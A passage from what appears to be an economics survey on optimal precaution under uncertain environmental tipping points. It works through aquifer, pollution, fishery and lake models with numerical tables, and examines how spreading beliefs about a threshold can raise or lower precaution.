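In Tsur and Zemel's model, D is the value of pumping at the recharge rate forever. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) proves the same rule under weaker assumptions. The rule uses the hazard instead of the one-period rule's density because this planner decides on each metre knowing that all the earlier ones were safe.

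To see how the spread of beliefs matters under this rule, suppose recharge supplies as much water each year as one metre of drawdown. The event then ends an income of g a year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, that income is worth g/0.05, so D is 20g and the loss-to-gain ratio D/g is 20. The pumps reach no deeper than 80 metres. The planner believes the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 − w and 50 + w metres.

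Once she is inside this range at depth x, the thresholds that remain possible lie between x and 50 + w, and the hazard is 1/(50 + w − x). Setting g equal to D times this hazard gives a stopping depth of

x = 50 + w − D/g.

When w is below D/(2g), this depth is shallower than the near edge of the range. The expected loss from even the first risky metre then exceeds the gain, so she stops at the edge, 50 − w. Precaution in the table is the distance between her stopping depth and the 80 metres she would choose without a threshold.

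| Half-width w | Stopping depth | Precaution | Chance that she triggers the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 30 | 0% |
| 5 | 45 | 35 | 0% |
| 10 | 40 | 40 | 0% |
| 15 | 45 | 35 | 33% |
| 20 | 50 | 30 | 50% |
| 30 | 60 | 20 | 67% |

Precaution rises until w reaches 10 and then falls, so irreversibility alone does not remove the reversal. At w = 20, she stops where she would if she knew the threshold was at 50 metres. At w = 30, she goes 10 metres deeper, despite a two-in-three chance of ruining the aquifer on the way.

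Her precaution declines gradually here instead of dropping to zero as in the one-period example. She can gain nothing more from the aquifer after the event, so she has no reason to rush through the dangerous range. When w exceeds 10, she always stops with exactly 20 metres of possible thresholds still ahead.

Greater uncertainty about the threshold makes her worse off even where it leads her to take less precaution. If she can pump fast enough that discounting during the descent matters little, her plan is worth 40g at w = 10 and about 33g at w = 30, on top of the recharge income. If she knew the threshold, she would stop just short of it, which would be worth 50g on average at any width. The value of locating the threshold without crossing it therefore grows from 10g to about 17g as w rises from 10 to 30, while her precaution halves from 40 metres to 20.

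The result does not depend on the sharp cutoffs of the uniform distribution. If her beliefs follow a bell curve with mean 50 and she starts from a shallow depth, under the same rule she stops at 44.5 metres when the standard deviation is 5 and at 44.1 when it is 7, which is close to the minimum stopping depth. The stopping depth then rises to 44.8 metres for a standard deviation of 10, 48.9 for 15 and 56 for 20.

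### The size of an irreversible loss

The turning point, w = D/(2g), is proportional to the loss-to-gain ratio, D/g. At a discount rate of 2 percent, the same recharge income is worth 50g, so precaution rises until w reaches 25. At 1 percent, the income is worth 100g and the turning point is 50. A range that wide already starts at the surface, so no symmetric uniform belief with a mean of 50 metres can be wide enough to make her less careful.

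Irreversibility therefore indirectly supports the common-sense view that more uncertainty calls for more precaution. It makes the loss large relative to the gain from one more step, particularly for a planner who gives the distant future nearly as much weight as the present. If the permanent loss is modest, or the planner discounts it heavily, greater uncertainty still reduces optimal precaution when the range of possible thresholds is moderately wide.

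The first step into the range becomes worthwhile at the same width as in the one-period problem, because at the near edge the planner has not yet run any risk and the hazard equals the density. She and the one-period planner behave differently only once they have entered the range.

### What survival rules out

When w is 30, the planner initially believes the threshold lies between 20 and 80 metres. At 20 metres the hazard is 1/60, and the expected loss from the next metre is a third of its gain. If she reaches 50 metres safely, she has ruled out the lower half of that range, and her best guess rises from 50 metres to 65. The hazard is now 1/30, and the expected loss from the next metre is two thirds of its gain. At 60 metres the hazard is 1/20 and the expected loss equals the gain, so she stops.

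Each metre she survives raises her estimate of how far the threshold is from the start, but the next metre is more dangerous than the last because the remaining possible thresholds lie in a shorter range. Her expected distance from the threshold falls from 30 metres at the start to 10 when she stops.

At any depth, the hazard depends only on how her beliefs are distributed below that depth. If her belief is uniform between a shallow edge a and a deep edge b, she stops at a or b − D/g, whichever is deeper. Suppose she starts with the range 40–60 and widens it only on the pessimistic side, to 20–60. She still stops at 40 metres unless the event happens first, which is now much more likely. If she instead widens it only on the optimistic side, to 40–80, she goes to 60 metres.

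A mean-preserving spread widens the range of possible thresholds equally in both directions. While the range is narrow, the decision-maker is unwilling to enter it, so she responds to the pessimistic end, where the threshold is closest. Once the range is wide enough for her to enter, each step she survives rules out the pessimistic positions she has passed. The remaining possibilities are the optimistic ones, which the spread has moved further away.

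### More careful than whom?

This seems to conflict with Tsur and Zemel's conclusion that an unknown threshold makes a planner more careful. In *Endangered aquifers* (2002), they report that the risk of an event typically leads to more conservative pumping than certainty does, but sometimes encourages a planner to pump harder while she can. They attribute the difference to what triggers the event and how much damage it does. When the trigger is a fixed but unknown threshold, they find an interval of depths at which the planner does best to keep the water level where it is.

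In Liski and Salanié's version, the interval runs from the stopping depth to the depth that would be best if no event could occur. A planner who starts above this interval lowers the water table to the stopping depth. A planner who starts inside it keeps the table where it is, because lowering it further is too risky and raising it would give up water without making her any safer.

The two findings are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. Tsur and Zemel compare an unknown threshold with a known one, or with none. As in the lake model, a planner who believes in a threshold never takes less precaution than one who believes in none. Provided she does not cross the threshold, she is also more careful than she would be if she knew its true position. With w = 30, she stops at 60 metres, and the thresholds still possible average 70 metres, so she leaves an average of 10 metres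 of safe drawdown unused. Tsur and Zemel describe the same loss in their abstract, where they write that inside the interval the planner refrains from extra pumping that would be beneficial under certainty.

Neither comparison is between wide and narrow beliefs. Tsur and Zemel measure prudence by the size of the interval. In the example, that size is the precaution shown in the table, which falls from 40 metres at w = 10 to 20 metres at w = 30. By their measure, some prudence is always optimal when the threshold is unknown, but a wider spread can reduce the optimal amount.

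Widening the range of possible thresholds raises the hazard at some depths and lowers it at others. When the range widens from 40–60 to 20–80 metres, the hazard rises from zero at depths between 20 and 40 metres but falls from 1/10 to 1/30 at 50 metres. More uncertainty therefore does not always mean more caution. It would if it raised the hazard at every depth, because the planner would then reach the point where g = λD sooner.

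### When the catastrophe takes time to appear

Assuming instant feedback is convenient but often unrealistic. Salt water may take years to reach the wells. Liski and Salanié give the example of the Greenland ice sheet, which may have passed its critical temperature as early as the 1970s without anyone being able to tell. They therefore distinguish between when the planner triggers a catastrophe and when it occurs.

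They illustrate this with a skater on thin ice. She enjoys herself more the further she goes from the shore, but the ice gets thinner. The first crack is the trigger, and the catastrophe occurs when the ice gives way. Between the two, she can still turn back, and the harm she suffers depends on how far from the shore she is when the ice breaks. Unlike the skater, Liski and Salanié's planner cannot see the crack and observes only whether the ice has broken.

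The absence of a catastrophe therefore no longer proves that past records were safe. Liski and Salanié define the legacy of the past as the probability that past actions have already triggered the catastrophe, given that it has not yet occurred. Suppose the aquifer planner believes that the threshold lies between 20 and 80 metres, and has just lowered the table quickly to 50. If salt water arrived as soon as the threshold was crossed, its absence would mean that her legacy was zero. If it takes ten years on average, with the same chance of arriving each year, her legacy is 50 percent on the first day, 27 percent after ten quiet years and 5 percent after thirty. Survival still gradually rules out a threshold between 20 and 50 metres, but this takes decades.

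A delay also reduces the present value of the loss. If a triggered catastrophe arrives at rate α per year and the discount rate is r, one dollar of damage has a present value of α/(α + r) dollars at the moment of triggering. With an average delay of ten years and a discount rate of 5 percent, that value is two thirds of a dollar. For a planner with no legacy, the effective loss-to-gain ratio in the example drops from 20 to 13.3, and precaution starts to fall at w = 6.7 instead of 10.

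### Fatalism or mitigation

How the planner should respond to a legacy depends on whether she can still limit the damage. Liski and Salanié calculate two target levels for the controlled quantity. The first is the level at which a planner would stop experimenting if she knew that she had triggered nothing so far. It satisfies

g = α/(α + r) · λ(x) D(x).

The second is the level she would aim for if she knew that the catastrophe was on its way. The probability of triggering it no longer matters then, only how much worse one more unit makes it, so the condition becomes

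g = α/(α + r) · D′(x),

where D′ is the extra damage per unit.

Their first theorem covers the case in which the second target is higher, because the planner can do little to reduce the damage. Starting from a low level, she never retreats, and she stops somewhere between the two targets. If π is the legacy when she stops, the condition there is a weighted average of the two:

g = α/(α + r) · [(1 − π) λD + π D′].

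A larger legacy goes with a higher stopping level, which Liski and Salanié call fatalism. In the aquifer example, a planner who suspects that seawater is already on its way pumps out fresh water while she still has it. If the damage doesn't depend on depth, D′ is zero, and a legacy of 30 percent at the stopping point cuts the expected loss from one more metre by 30 percent.

Fatalism can also make it optimal to abandon caution completely, which instant feedback had ruled out. In Liski and Salanié's carbon budget model, cumulative emissions trigger a catastrophe at an unknown total. If cutting emissions does little to reduce the damage and the initial legacy exceeds a critical value, the best plan is to emit at the maximum rate until the catastrophe occurs. With a smaller legacy, the planner stops at a finite total.

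The second theorem covers the opposite case, where damage depends strongly on the level when the catastrophe occurs. Here a larger legacy makes the planner more careful in the short run. She may first retreat, as the skater does when she heads for the shore. If no catastrophe occurs, the legacy fades and she moves forward again. Her final level does not depend on the initial size of the legacy.

Liski and Salanié simulate both cases for a pandemic in which too many infections may collapse the health system. With a high weight on production, the targets are 50 infections (in the model's units) if no collapse is pending and 110 if collapse is certain. Starting from 32, the planner lets infections grow, and lets them grow further if the initial legacy is larger. With a high weight on lives and a starting level of 230, the planner orders a complete lockdown, relaxes it gradually as the legacy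 fades, and eventually lets infections return to 230. A larger initial legacy lengthens the lockdown.

They suggest that such beliefs could explain why Sweden was lenient towards Covid-19 while Finland and Norway were strict, since Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, regarded the virus as essentially uncontainable. Sweden's response fits the first theorem. Finland and Norway fit less well, because the best path never reduces infections in the fatalistic case, and in the other case a strict lockdown is best when the legacy is large, not when it is small.

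Both theorems concern the size of the legacy. Liski and Salanié do not vary the spread of beliefs, but doing so would change the legacy as well as the hazard. Suppose a planner moved quickly from a safe level to 45 ten years ago, the average delay is ten years, and her mean estimate of the threshold was 50. If her beliefs ranged over 40–60, her legacy is now 11 percent. If they ranged over 20–80, it is 21 percent, because she has tried more of the levels where the threshold might have been.

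If the planner cannot reduce the damage, a larger legacy makes her less careful. Once her beliefs are wide, widening them further also lowers the hazard, so both effects weaken precaution. If she can reduce the damage, the larger legacy makes her more careful, while the lower hazard still makes her less so. In the carbon-budget example with strong mitigation, she cuts back if her legacy exceeds the gain from one more unit divided by the discounted damage that the unit would add to a pending catastrophe. If this ratio is 15 percent, the planner with narrow beliefs stays at 45, while the planner with wide beliefs cuts back and returns to 45 only after the danger has faded.

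A wide spread can justify more caution now and still make the planner bolder in the longer run. If she starts from a low level in the same example, she ends at the level where she would stop if there were no legacy. Once this level lies inside the range of her beliefs, each further unit of half-width raises it by less than half a unit, compared with a full unit when the damage is constant.

### Acting without knowing whether it is too late

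Guillouet and Martimort also study a planner who can't tell whether she has passed the tipping point, but in their model she can never reduce the accumulated stock. Passing the tipping point raises the arrival rate of a catastrophe from zero to a fixed level, and no later action changes that rate. A planner who is sure she has passed it therefore has no reason to hold back and chooses whatever is best for the current period. Precaution here means how far a planner's action is below this short-sighted choice.

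In Guillouet and Martimort's numerical example, the short-sighted action is 2. A planner who knows that the tipping point lies at a stock of 10 starts at 0.59. A second planner thinks there is a 90 percent chance that she passed the tipping point before she began, and a 10 percent chance that it lies at 10. She starts at about 1.85, since restraint is probably pointless. But if she had passed it, a catastrophe would probably strike soon, so each period without one is strong evidence that she hasn't. After about five periods, the probability that she has passed it falls to 6 percent, and from then on she acts more cautiously than the first planner until her stock reaches 10. Guillouet and Martimort call this a pseudo-learning effect, because she learns only from the absence of a catastrophe.

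If the tipping point could lie anywhere in a continuous range, a third effect appears near the top of that range. A planner who cannot observe the crossing is by then almost certain that she has passed the tipping point, so she raises her action towards the short-sighted level. With the discount rate and catastrophe rate from the numerical example, a planner who would notice the crossing at once would hold her action to about a tenth of the short-sighted level just before the top. She would know that she had not yet crossed and still had something to protect.

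None of this isolates the effect of spread. Moving 90 percent of the probability from 10 to zero lowers the average position from 10 to 1, so the second planner is more pessimistic as well as less certain. Guillouet and Martimort change the distribution more generally, by raising the hazard by the same small amount at every stock. This lowers the planner's first action, under technical conditions that they could not derive from simpler assumptions. But it also shifts the tipping point towards earlier positions, and that kind of change makes Tsur and Zemel's planner more careful too. Their exponential case cannot separate a change in the mean from a change in spread either, because the mean and standard deviation of an exponential distribution are always equal.

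### Reserves that fluctuate by themselves

In all these models, the controlled quantity changes only as the planner decides. *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points* (Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues, 2026) adds random shocks. The planner decides when to extract from a resource whose reserves also rise and fall by chance, and the system tips irreversibly the first time reserves fall to an unknown level. Even when she extracts nothing, random losses can therefore tip the system or let her learn that a new low is safe.

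Her position is defined by the current reserves and the lowest level they have reached. While reserves are above that low, she faces no immediate risk and learns nothing about the threshold. When extraction can wait, her best policy is to let reserves build up to a certain ceiling and take only what exceeds it. A higher ceiling leaves a larger buffer against bad luck, so the ceiling's height measures how cautious she is.

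Décamps and colleagues find that the ceiling is lower when a planner knows only that the threshold lies at or below the historic low than when she knows it lies exactly there. They describe the uncertain planner as less cautious, but her situation is also better because the threshold is probably further away. The comparison does not hold the mean fixed, so it provides little evidence about the effect of spread alone.

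Survival has the same one-sided effect in their equation for the ceiling as in the aquifer case. The ceiling at a given historic low depends only on how her beliefs are distributed below that low. If she first thought the threshold equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some highest level, that highest level does not affect the ceiling once reserves have safely fallen below it.

If reserves are high, the planner may even want to find the threshold quickly by extracting a large amount at once. But a single large withdrawal could go far past the threshold and leave too little for the poorer system that follows. Décamps and colleagues show that no exactly optimal policy exists in this case. The planner can come close to the best result by extracting very fast but continuously, so that she can stop as soon as the system tips.

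## Catastrophes that arrive at random, and the effect of background shocks

Décamps and colleagues add random shocks to a fixed threshold, but many other models have no fixed threshold. In these models, the catastrophe has some chance of striking each year, and a planner who leaves the system as it is faces the same chance again the next year. This chance per unit of time is the arrival rate, which economists often call the hazard rate. If the arrival rate is constant at a per year, the system survives for t years with probability e^(−at) and the average wait is 1/a years, so a rate of 5 percent means an average wait of 20 years.

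*Renewable Natural Resources with Tipping Points* (2025) attributes tipping in such models largely to outside factors that the models leave out. The planner may still have some influence, since a drought or heatwave is more likely to ruin a system already in poor condition.

### What one more unit of pollution adds to the risk

Write a(P) for the arrival rate at pollution level P, and D(P) for the loss when the catastrophe comes, which is the value of the intact system minus its value afterwards. The expected loss per year is a(P)D(P). One more unit of pollution changes it by

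a′(P)D(P) + a(P)D′(P).

A planner who settles at a steady level of pollution weighs this sum together with the ordinary damage from one more unit. The term a′D is the added expected loss from making the catastrophe more likely, which is zero if she cannot affect the arrival rate and positive if pollution raises it. The term aD′ reflects how pollution changes the amount she would lose in a catastrophe, and it can be positive or negative. Much of the disagreement over whether risk calls for caution comes from differences in the sign of D′.

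### When the planner expects to lose everything

A landowner whose trees may burn down gains less from letting them grow, so he should cut them sooner than if there were no risk of fire. Clarke and Reed (1994), in *Consumption/pollution tradeoffs in an environment vulnerable to pollution-related catastrophic collapse*, studied a similar problem for a society whose environment may collapse irreversibly. In their model, more pollution either raises the risk of collapse at any moment or leaves it unchanged.

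Reed and Echavarría Heras, in *The Conservation and Exploitation of Vulnerable Resources*, set out the mathematics and report results from an earlier paper by Reed and Clarke on the same problem. After the collapse, society's well-being drops to a low level U₀ for good. If U is well-being before the collapse and δ is the discount rate, the planner maximises

∫ e^(−δt − y(t)) [U − U₀] dt,

where y(t) is the arrival rate added up from the start to time t. If the arrival rate is a constant a, then y(t) = at, and the risk works exactly like an increase in the discount rate from δ to δ + a. With both at 5 percent, a dollar of benefit ten years from now is worth 37 cents today instead of 61. The planner cares less about the future because she may not have one, so she chooses more consumption and more pollution than she would without the risk. The charge that polluters should pay per unit also falls.

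If the collapse arrives at a constant rate, its severity doesn't affect how much the planner pollutes, because U₀, the payoff after the collapse, adds the same amount to the expected payoff of every plan.

If pollution raises the arrival rate and the collapse is bad enough, the result reverses. Consumption and pollution are lower than without the risk, and the charge is higher. Between these cases, either effect can outweigh the other, which is why other economists cite Clarke and Reed as showing that the answer is ambiguous.

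### A fishery that collapses or grows more slowly

In a fishery model, Polasky and colleagues vary whether the manager's harvest affects the arrival rate of the shift, and whether the shift wipes out the fish or only slows their growth. Without risk, the manager would keep the stock s at which G′(s) = r, where G is the yearly growth of the stock and r is the discount rate. Precaution here is how far the best stock under risk lies above that level.

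If the fish face a constant hazard rate a of dying out, the condition becomes G′(s) = r + a, so she keeps fewer fish. The landowner cuts his trees early for the same reason.

If the shift only slows growth, a constant arrival rate doesn't change the optimal harvest before the shift. The manager can still sell her remaining fish at the same price when the shift comes, so she has no reason to catch them early. She also has no reason to leave more fish in the sea, because that wouldn't delay the shift. This result relies on Polasky and colleagues' assumption that she can sell any quantity at once without lowering the price.

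If a larger stock makes the shift less likely and the shift slows growth, she always keeps more fish. If a larger stock makes a complete collapse less likely, the condition is

G′(s) = r + a + a′G/(r + a),

where a′ is negative. The added a tells her to sell before the fish are gone, and the last term tells her to protect them.

The table shows how the balance changes as the risk grows. It uses Polasky and colleagues' illustrative growth curves, in which the shift lowers the stock the sea can support from 1 to 0.75. The discount rate is 5 percent, and the arrival rate is inversely proportional to the stock.

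| Arrival rate at the best stock | Best stock if the fish may die out | Best stock if growth may slow |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| 2% | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| 5% | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| 20% | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 40% | 0.50 | 0.52 |

When a random catastrophe can wipe out the fish, precaution rises and then falls as the arrival rate increases, even though there is no threshold to be uncertain about. At a higher arrival rate, an extra fish in the stock lowers the rate by more, but the fishery is also worth less. Its value falls from 20 years' catch without risk to about two years' catch at an arrival rate of 40 percent. The gain from protecting the fishery therefore levels off, while the incentive to sell early keeps growing. Once the rate passes 47.5 percent, the manager does best to sell the whole stock immediately.

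If the risk is that growth will slow, she has no such incentive to sell early, and precaution levels off but doesn't fall. Polasky and colleagues expect intermediate results when a shift destroys part of the stock.

### Pollution that does more harm after the shift

*Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control* (de Zeeuw and Zemel, 2012) examines a shift that society survives but that makes each level of pollution more harmful. Damage is proportional to the square of the pollution stock, and the shift permanently raises the multiplier. Unlike in either fishery case, a constant arrival rate makes the planner more careful, because pollution she leaves behind will do more harm after the shift than before it, so D′ is positive.

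In this example, a tenth of the pollution decays each year and the discount rate is 5 percent. Emissions of E yield a yearly benefit of 10E − E²/2. A pollution stock of P causes yearly damage of 0.0025P² before the shift and three times as much after it. The best long-run stock is 75 if no shift can happen, and 50 once it has happened. The last column applies de Zeeuw and Zemel's formula for a "doomsday" event, after which nothing has any value.

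| Constant arrival rate | Best stock if damage may triple | Best stock if all value may end |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75 | 75 |
| 2% | 72 | 77 |
| 5% | 68 | 80 |
| 10% | 64 | 83 |
| 20% | 60 | 88 |

It is optimal to pollute less under the threat of the smaller disaster but more under the threat of the total one. De Zeeuw and Zemel attribute this to how the loss depends on pollution. In a total disaster, the planner loses the value of the intact system, and more pollution makes that loss smaller because it lowers the system's value. At a stock above about 133 in the example, this value is negative, and the planner would prefer the system to end. De Zeeuw and Zemel therefore advise care in using doomsday models to set policy. When they instead let the damage multiplier grow without limit, the optimal stock shrinks towards zero.

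If pollution also raises the arrival rate, the a′D part is no longer zero and the planner pollutes still less. The best stock before the shift may even be below 50, the level she would choose afterwards, because before the shift she is trying to prevent the catastrophe as well as limit damage. In the example, where the arrival rate is 5 percent at a stock of 50, this happens if one more unit of pollution raises the rate by more than 0.4 percentage points.

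De Zeeuw and Zemel also let the planner pay in advance to reduce the damage after the shift, for example by strengthening dikes. If this is cheap, she pays at once. If it is expensive, she never pays, and if the cost is intermediate, she waits until pollution reaches a certain level. A planner who intends to pay later emits more from the start because she expects a smaller loss.

### Catastrophes that society can repair

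Tsur and Zemel (1998), in *Pollution control in an uncertain environment*, find that irreversible events may lead to more pollution, but that reversible ones lead to less under quite general conditions, whether they can happen once or repeatedly.

In the simplest case, society incurs a fixed penalty K each time and then carries on as before. The loss D is always K, so D′ is zero and only a′K remains, which cannot be negative. Doubling the arrival rate at every level of pollution doubles a′K. In the fishery, by contrast, a higher arrival rate reduced the value of what the manager was protecting. A society that recovers after every event has the same future to protect however often events occur, so higher risk never gives it a reason to take what it can before the next one.

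The lake model gives a different result because very large shocks there weaken the manager's influence over the chance of a crossing.

### Random decay and a possible jump in damage

*Precaution under mixed uncertainty* (Zemel, 2012) models pollution that decays at a randomly fluctuating rate and whose damage may jump at an unknown time. Either risk alone makes the planner more careful. When both are present, increasing the variance of the decay rate first strengthens and then weakens the planner's response to the possible jump.

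Adding random decay to the previous example reproduces all three findings and shows how they can arise. The jump's arrival rate is 5 percent whatever the planner does. The stock changes randomly each year in proportion to its size, so a standard deviation of 0.4 means typical swings of about 40 percent. For simplicity, the example lets the planner remove pollution when the stock is very high. The stocks in the table are long-run averages.

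| Standard deviation of yearly shocks | Best stock, no jump possible | Best stock, jump possible | Response to the possible jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 68 | 6.8 |
| 0.2 | 72 | 64 | 7.4 |
| 0.3 | 67 | 59 | 8.1 |
| 0.4 | 57 | 49 | 8.2 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 34 | 5.7 |
| 0.6 | 21 | 19 | 1.7 |

Random decay of the pollution stock is by itself a reason for caution. Damage grows with the square of the stock, so a random rise in the stock adds more damage than an equal fall prevents. The random swings are also proportional to the stock, so keeping the stock lower makes them smaller.

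Moderate shocks strengthen the response to the jump because they make harm last longer. With no shocks and no new emissions, the square of the stock would shrink by about 20 percent a year. If shocks had a standard deviation of 0.4, its average would shrink by only 4 percent a year, because that average includes cases where the pollution lingers. More of the harm from today's emissions would then fall after the jump, when the same stock does three times the damage.

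Large shocks weaken the response because the planner is already very careful. At a standard deviation of 0.6, she keeps a stock of only 21 even if no jump is possible, and any excess declines at 24 percent a year, compared with 12 percent without shocks. The jump takes 20 years on average to arrive, and by then little of today's pollution remains. Further cuts would also sacrifice more, because her emissions have already fallen from 7.5 units a year to 2.1, raising the value of the last unit from 2.5 to 7.9.

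The rise and fall resembles the one in the lake model, and Zemel presents his result as confirming findings from discrete-time models. But here the planner in the table responds less to the jump because the shocks have already led her to make most of the cuts she would have made in response to it. A falling local density plays no part in the decline, because she has no influence over the chance of a jump at any level of variance for larger shocks to weaken.

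Her total precaution never falls as the shocks increase. It grows from 7 units to 56, measured from the stock of 75 that she would choose without either risk. If pollution also raised the arrival rate, the lake mechanism could appear as well, and we could not tell from the shape of the curve alone which of the two mechanisms was operating.

### Unknown position and random timing

In these models, the counterpart of the local density is a′, the amount by which one more unit of pollution raises the arrival rate. Suppose the threshold is known, the system sits below it, and a new, normally distributed shock hits every year. Larger shocks can then raise the yearly chance of a crossing while lowering a′, just as wider beliefs can raise the crossing probability while lowering the local density in the one-period problem. A fall in a′ can therefore reproduce the central result about threshold uncertainty,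 if beliefs about the threshold cause the fall.

The other effects look similar but have different causes. Clarke and Reed's planner pollutes more because she discounts a future that may not come, and Polasky and colleagues' manager eventually sells her fish for the same reason. Neither has become less sure where a threshold lies. A higher arrival rate means the catastrophe is expected sooner, and in one sense it makes the date more certain, since doubling a constant rate halves both the average wait and its standard deviation. Zemel's random decay is a shock to the system itself. The fatalism of a planner who may already have triggered a delayed catastrophe does depend on where she thinks the threshold was, but it comes from the lasting effects of her past actions.

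Reed and Echavarría Heras suggest an arrival rate that rises with pollution as a simple way to represent thresholds whose levels are largely unknown. This is reasonable for a single decision but not for repeated ones, because a planner learns about the threshold from surviving. Polasky and colleagues acknowledge that their approach leaves out learning about the probability of a shift. Suppose a planner holds pollution at a level that carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe. If the risk comes from yearly shocks around a known threshold, she faces it again every year, but if it comes from not knowing where a fixed threshold lies, she faces it only once, provided there are no shocks or delays.

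## Numerical studies of lakes and climate thresholds

When a lake recovers slowly, or when climate and economy affect each other, there is usually no formula for the best policy, so economists compute it numerically. Bond and Loomis (2008), in *Using Numerical Dynamic Programming to Compare Passive and Active Learning*, describe a typical method. They divide the possible phosphorus levels, beliefs and runoff limits into a grid and guess the lake's value at each grid point. For every point, the computer tries each runoff limit, adds this year's payoff to the guessed value of the lake's likely state next year, and keeps the highest total. These totals become the new guess, and the computer repeats the calculation until the values stop changing.

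A numerical model can be far more realistic than one with an exact solution. But it gives results only for the cases that modellers run, so they may miss a rise and fall in precaution if they compare too few beliefs about the threshold or use too coarse a grid.

### A lake that always recycles or never does

Peterson, Carpenter and Brock, whose parameter values Brozović and Schlenker used, modeled a lake manager who considers two rival theories. According to Bond and Loomis, the lake recycles phosphorus at no phosphorus level under one theory and at every level under the other. The manager updates her confidence in each theory as yearly data come in. Neither theory contains a threshold that she could avoid crossing.

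Under Brozović and Schlenker's formula, the manager's best combined loading in this case is the target stock minus rp, where r is the recycled amount and p is the probability she gives to recycling. With a target of 0.683 and r = 0.2, she chooses 0.683 when p is zero, 0.583 when p is one half and 0.483 when p is one. The expected stock is 0.683 in all three cases. She reduces loading to offset the phosphorus she expects the lake to add, but she takes no precaution, because under both theories nothing she does affects whether recycling occurs. Brozović and Schlenker list this study among those that found threshold uncertainty to have little or no effect on precaution, but the study's design made that result unavoidable.

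In Peterson, Carpenter and Brock's simulations, managers overload the lake, which then repeatedly collapses and recovers. Suppose the lake has a threshold at 0.7. While the water is clear, the manager grows confident that there is no recycling and lets the expected stock rise to 0.683. Yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.14, so the stock then has about a 45 percent chance of reaching 0.7. Once the lake turns murky, a few years of data convince her that it always recycles. She cuts the loading to 0.483, the lake eventually clears, and she again grows confident that there is no recycling. Brozović and Schlenker object that these collapses happen because the manager isn't allowed to recognise that a threshold exists, not because she maximises payoffs.

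### Did the older simulations already contain the reversal?

Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999), in *Management of Eutrophication for Lakes Subject to Potentially Irreversible Change*, computed the best phosphorus input for lakes that recover at once, lakes with hysteresis and lakes that cannot recover through lower inputs alone. They compared a fully predictable lake with lakes in which the weather varies, policy takes effect late or the manager is unsure of the lake's parameters. The best input was usually higher for the predictable lake. They concluded that managers should set targets below those from traditional deterministic models.

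This result compares a model with uncertainty to one without, and it can hold whether further uncertainty raises or lowers precaution. In Brozović and Schlenker's lake model, for example, optimal loading was lower at every positive standard deviation than under certainty, even where more uncertainty reduced precaution. Comparing certainty with a single uncertain case would correctly show that uncertainty calls for less loading, but not that precaution rises and then falls as uncertainty grows.

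*Optimal phosphorus loading for a potentially eutrophic lake* (Ludwig, Carpenter and Brock, 2002; journal version 2003) also accounts for phosphorus that builds up slowly in the sediment and makes the lake easier to tip. Once the sediment holds enough, it may be best to give up on clear water and use the lake for disposal, although this conclusion depends heavily on the discount rate.

Brozović and Schlenker claim that some results in both studies show precaution rising and then falling as uncertainty grows. They say that Carpenter and colleagues did not report the pattern and that Ludwig and colleagues dismissed it as a numerical artefact, and they blame the coarse resolution of the calculations. They base this reading on their own exact solution, which can also be used to see what a coarse grid would do. In the table, the manager of their lake again expects the threshold to be 0.983, but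 may choose only loadings that are multiples of 0.05.

| Standard deviation of beliefs | Exact best loading | Best loading on the grid | Exact precaution | Precaution on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.644 | 0.65 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.623 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.591 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 0.570 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 0.4 | 0.561 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.557 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
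| 1.0 | 0.561 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The loading on the grid never rises again, because the true increase, from 0.557 to 0.561, is much smaller than one grid step. Precaution on the grid rises, falls, rises and falls again. The first fall, between 0.1 and 0.2, is an artefact, since exact precaution rises there, but the later fall is real. A modeller who saw both falls in the same output could reasonably have distrusted both.

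In this example, using the point on the coarse grid nearest the true optimum lowers the lake's yearly payoff by only a fraction of a percent. A calculation can therefore come close to maximum welfare and still get the pattern of precaution wrong.

Brozović and Schlenker's explanation is therefore plausible, but the example also gives reason not to rely on it too much, because a coarse grid can create reversals as well as hide them. An irregular curve in an older study is thus weak evidence for their explanation. Running the older models on a finer grid would test it directly, since an artefact would shrink with the step size while a real decline would remain.

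### Learning by disturbing the lake

A manager learns little about how close a lake is to its threshold while the lake stays clear, so she may want to disturb it on purpose. Bond and Loomis study a lake whose threshold is either 0.2 or 0.7. They compare two managers who update their beliefs every year. The passive manager chooses each load as if her beliefs would never change again, while the active manager takes into account what she will learn from it. Bond and Loomis call any difference between the two managers' loads experimentation.

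In this lake, a year's data distinguish the two theories only if the stock lies between 0.2 and 0.7, because both theories predict no recycling below 0.2 and recycling above 0.7. With Peterson, Carpenter and Brock's values, the predictions within this range differ by 0.2 units of phosphorus, compared with random variation of 0.14. Data from a typical year in this range multiply the odds on the true theory by about 2.7, and data from three such years multiply them by about 20.

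More pollution therefore does not always give the manager more information. If she aims for a stock of 0.683, she has a 45 percent chance of ending up at 0.7 or above, where she learns nothing. Aiming for 0.6 lowers that chance to 24 percent, so experimenting in this lake may mean releasing less phosphorus.

Bond and Loomis find that some experimentation is optimal over a large range of phosphorus levels and beliefs, but that its expected benefit is small. This is probably in part because ordinary management and random weather already generate much of the same information. The benefit the manager eventually gets may depend critically on which threshold is the true one.

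The simulations do not isolate the effect of uncertainty. If the manager raises her probability for the lower threshold from zero to one half, the standard deviation of her beliefs grows from zero to 0.25, but the mean also falls from 0.7 to 0.45. Because she considers only two fixed thresholds, she cannot become more or less uncertain without the mean changing too.

Rogers compares a "learning" model of a shallow lake with a "no learning" version. In the learning model, the manager reshapes her probability distribution for the threshold and also moves the boundary between the phosphorus levels that could contain it and those that could not. In several simulations, Rogers varies only the lower or only the upper bound of the initial beliefs, which also changes their mean.

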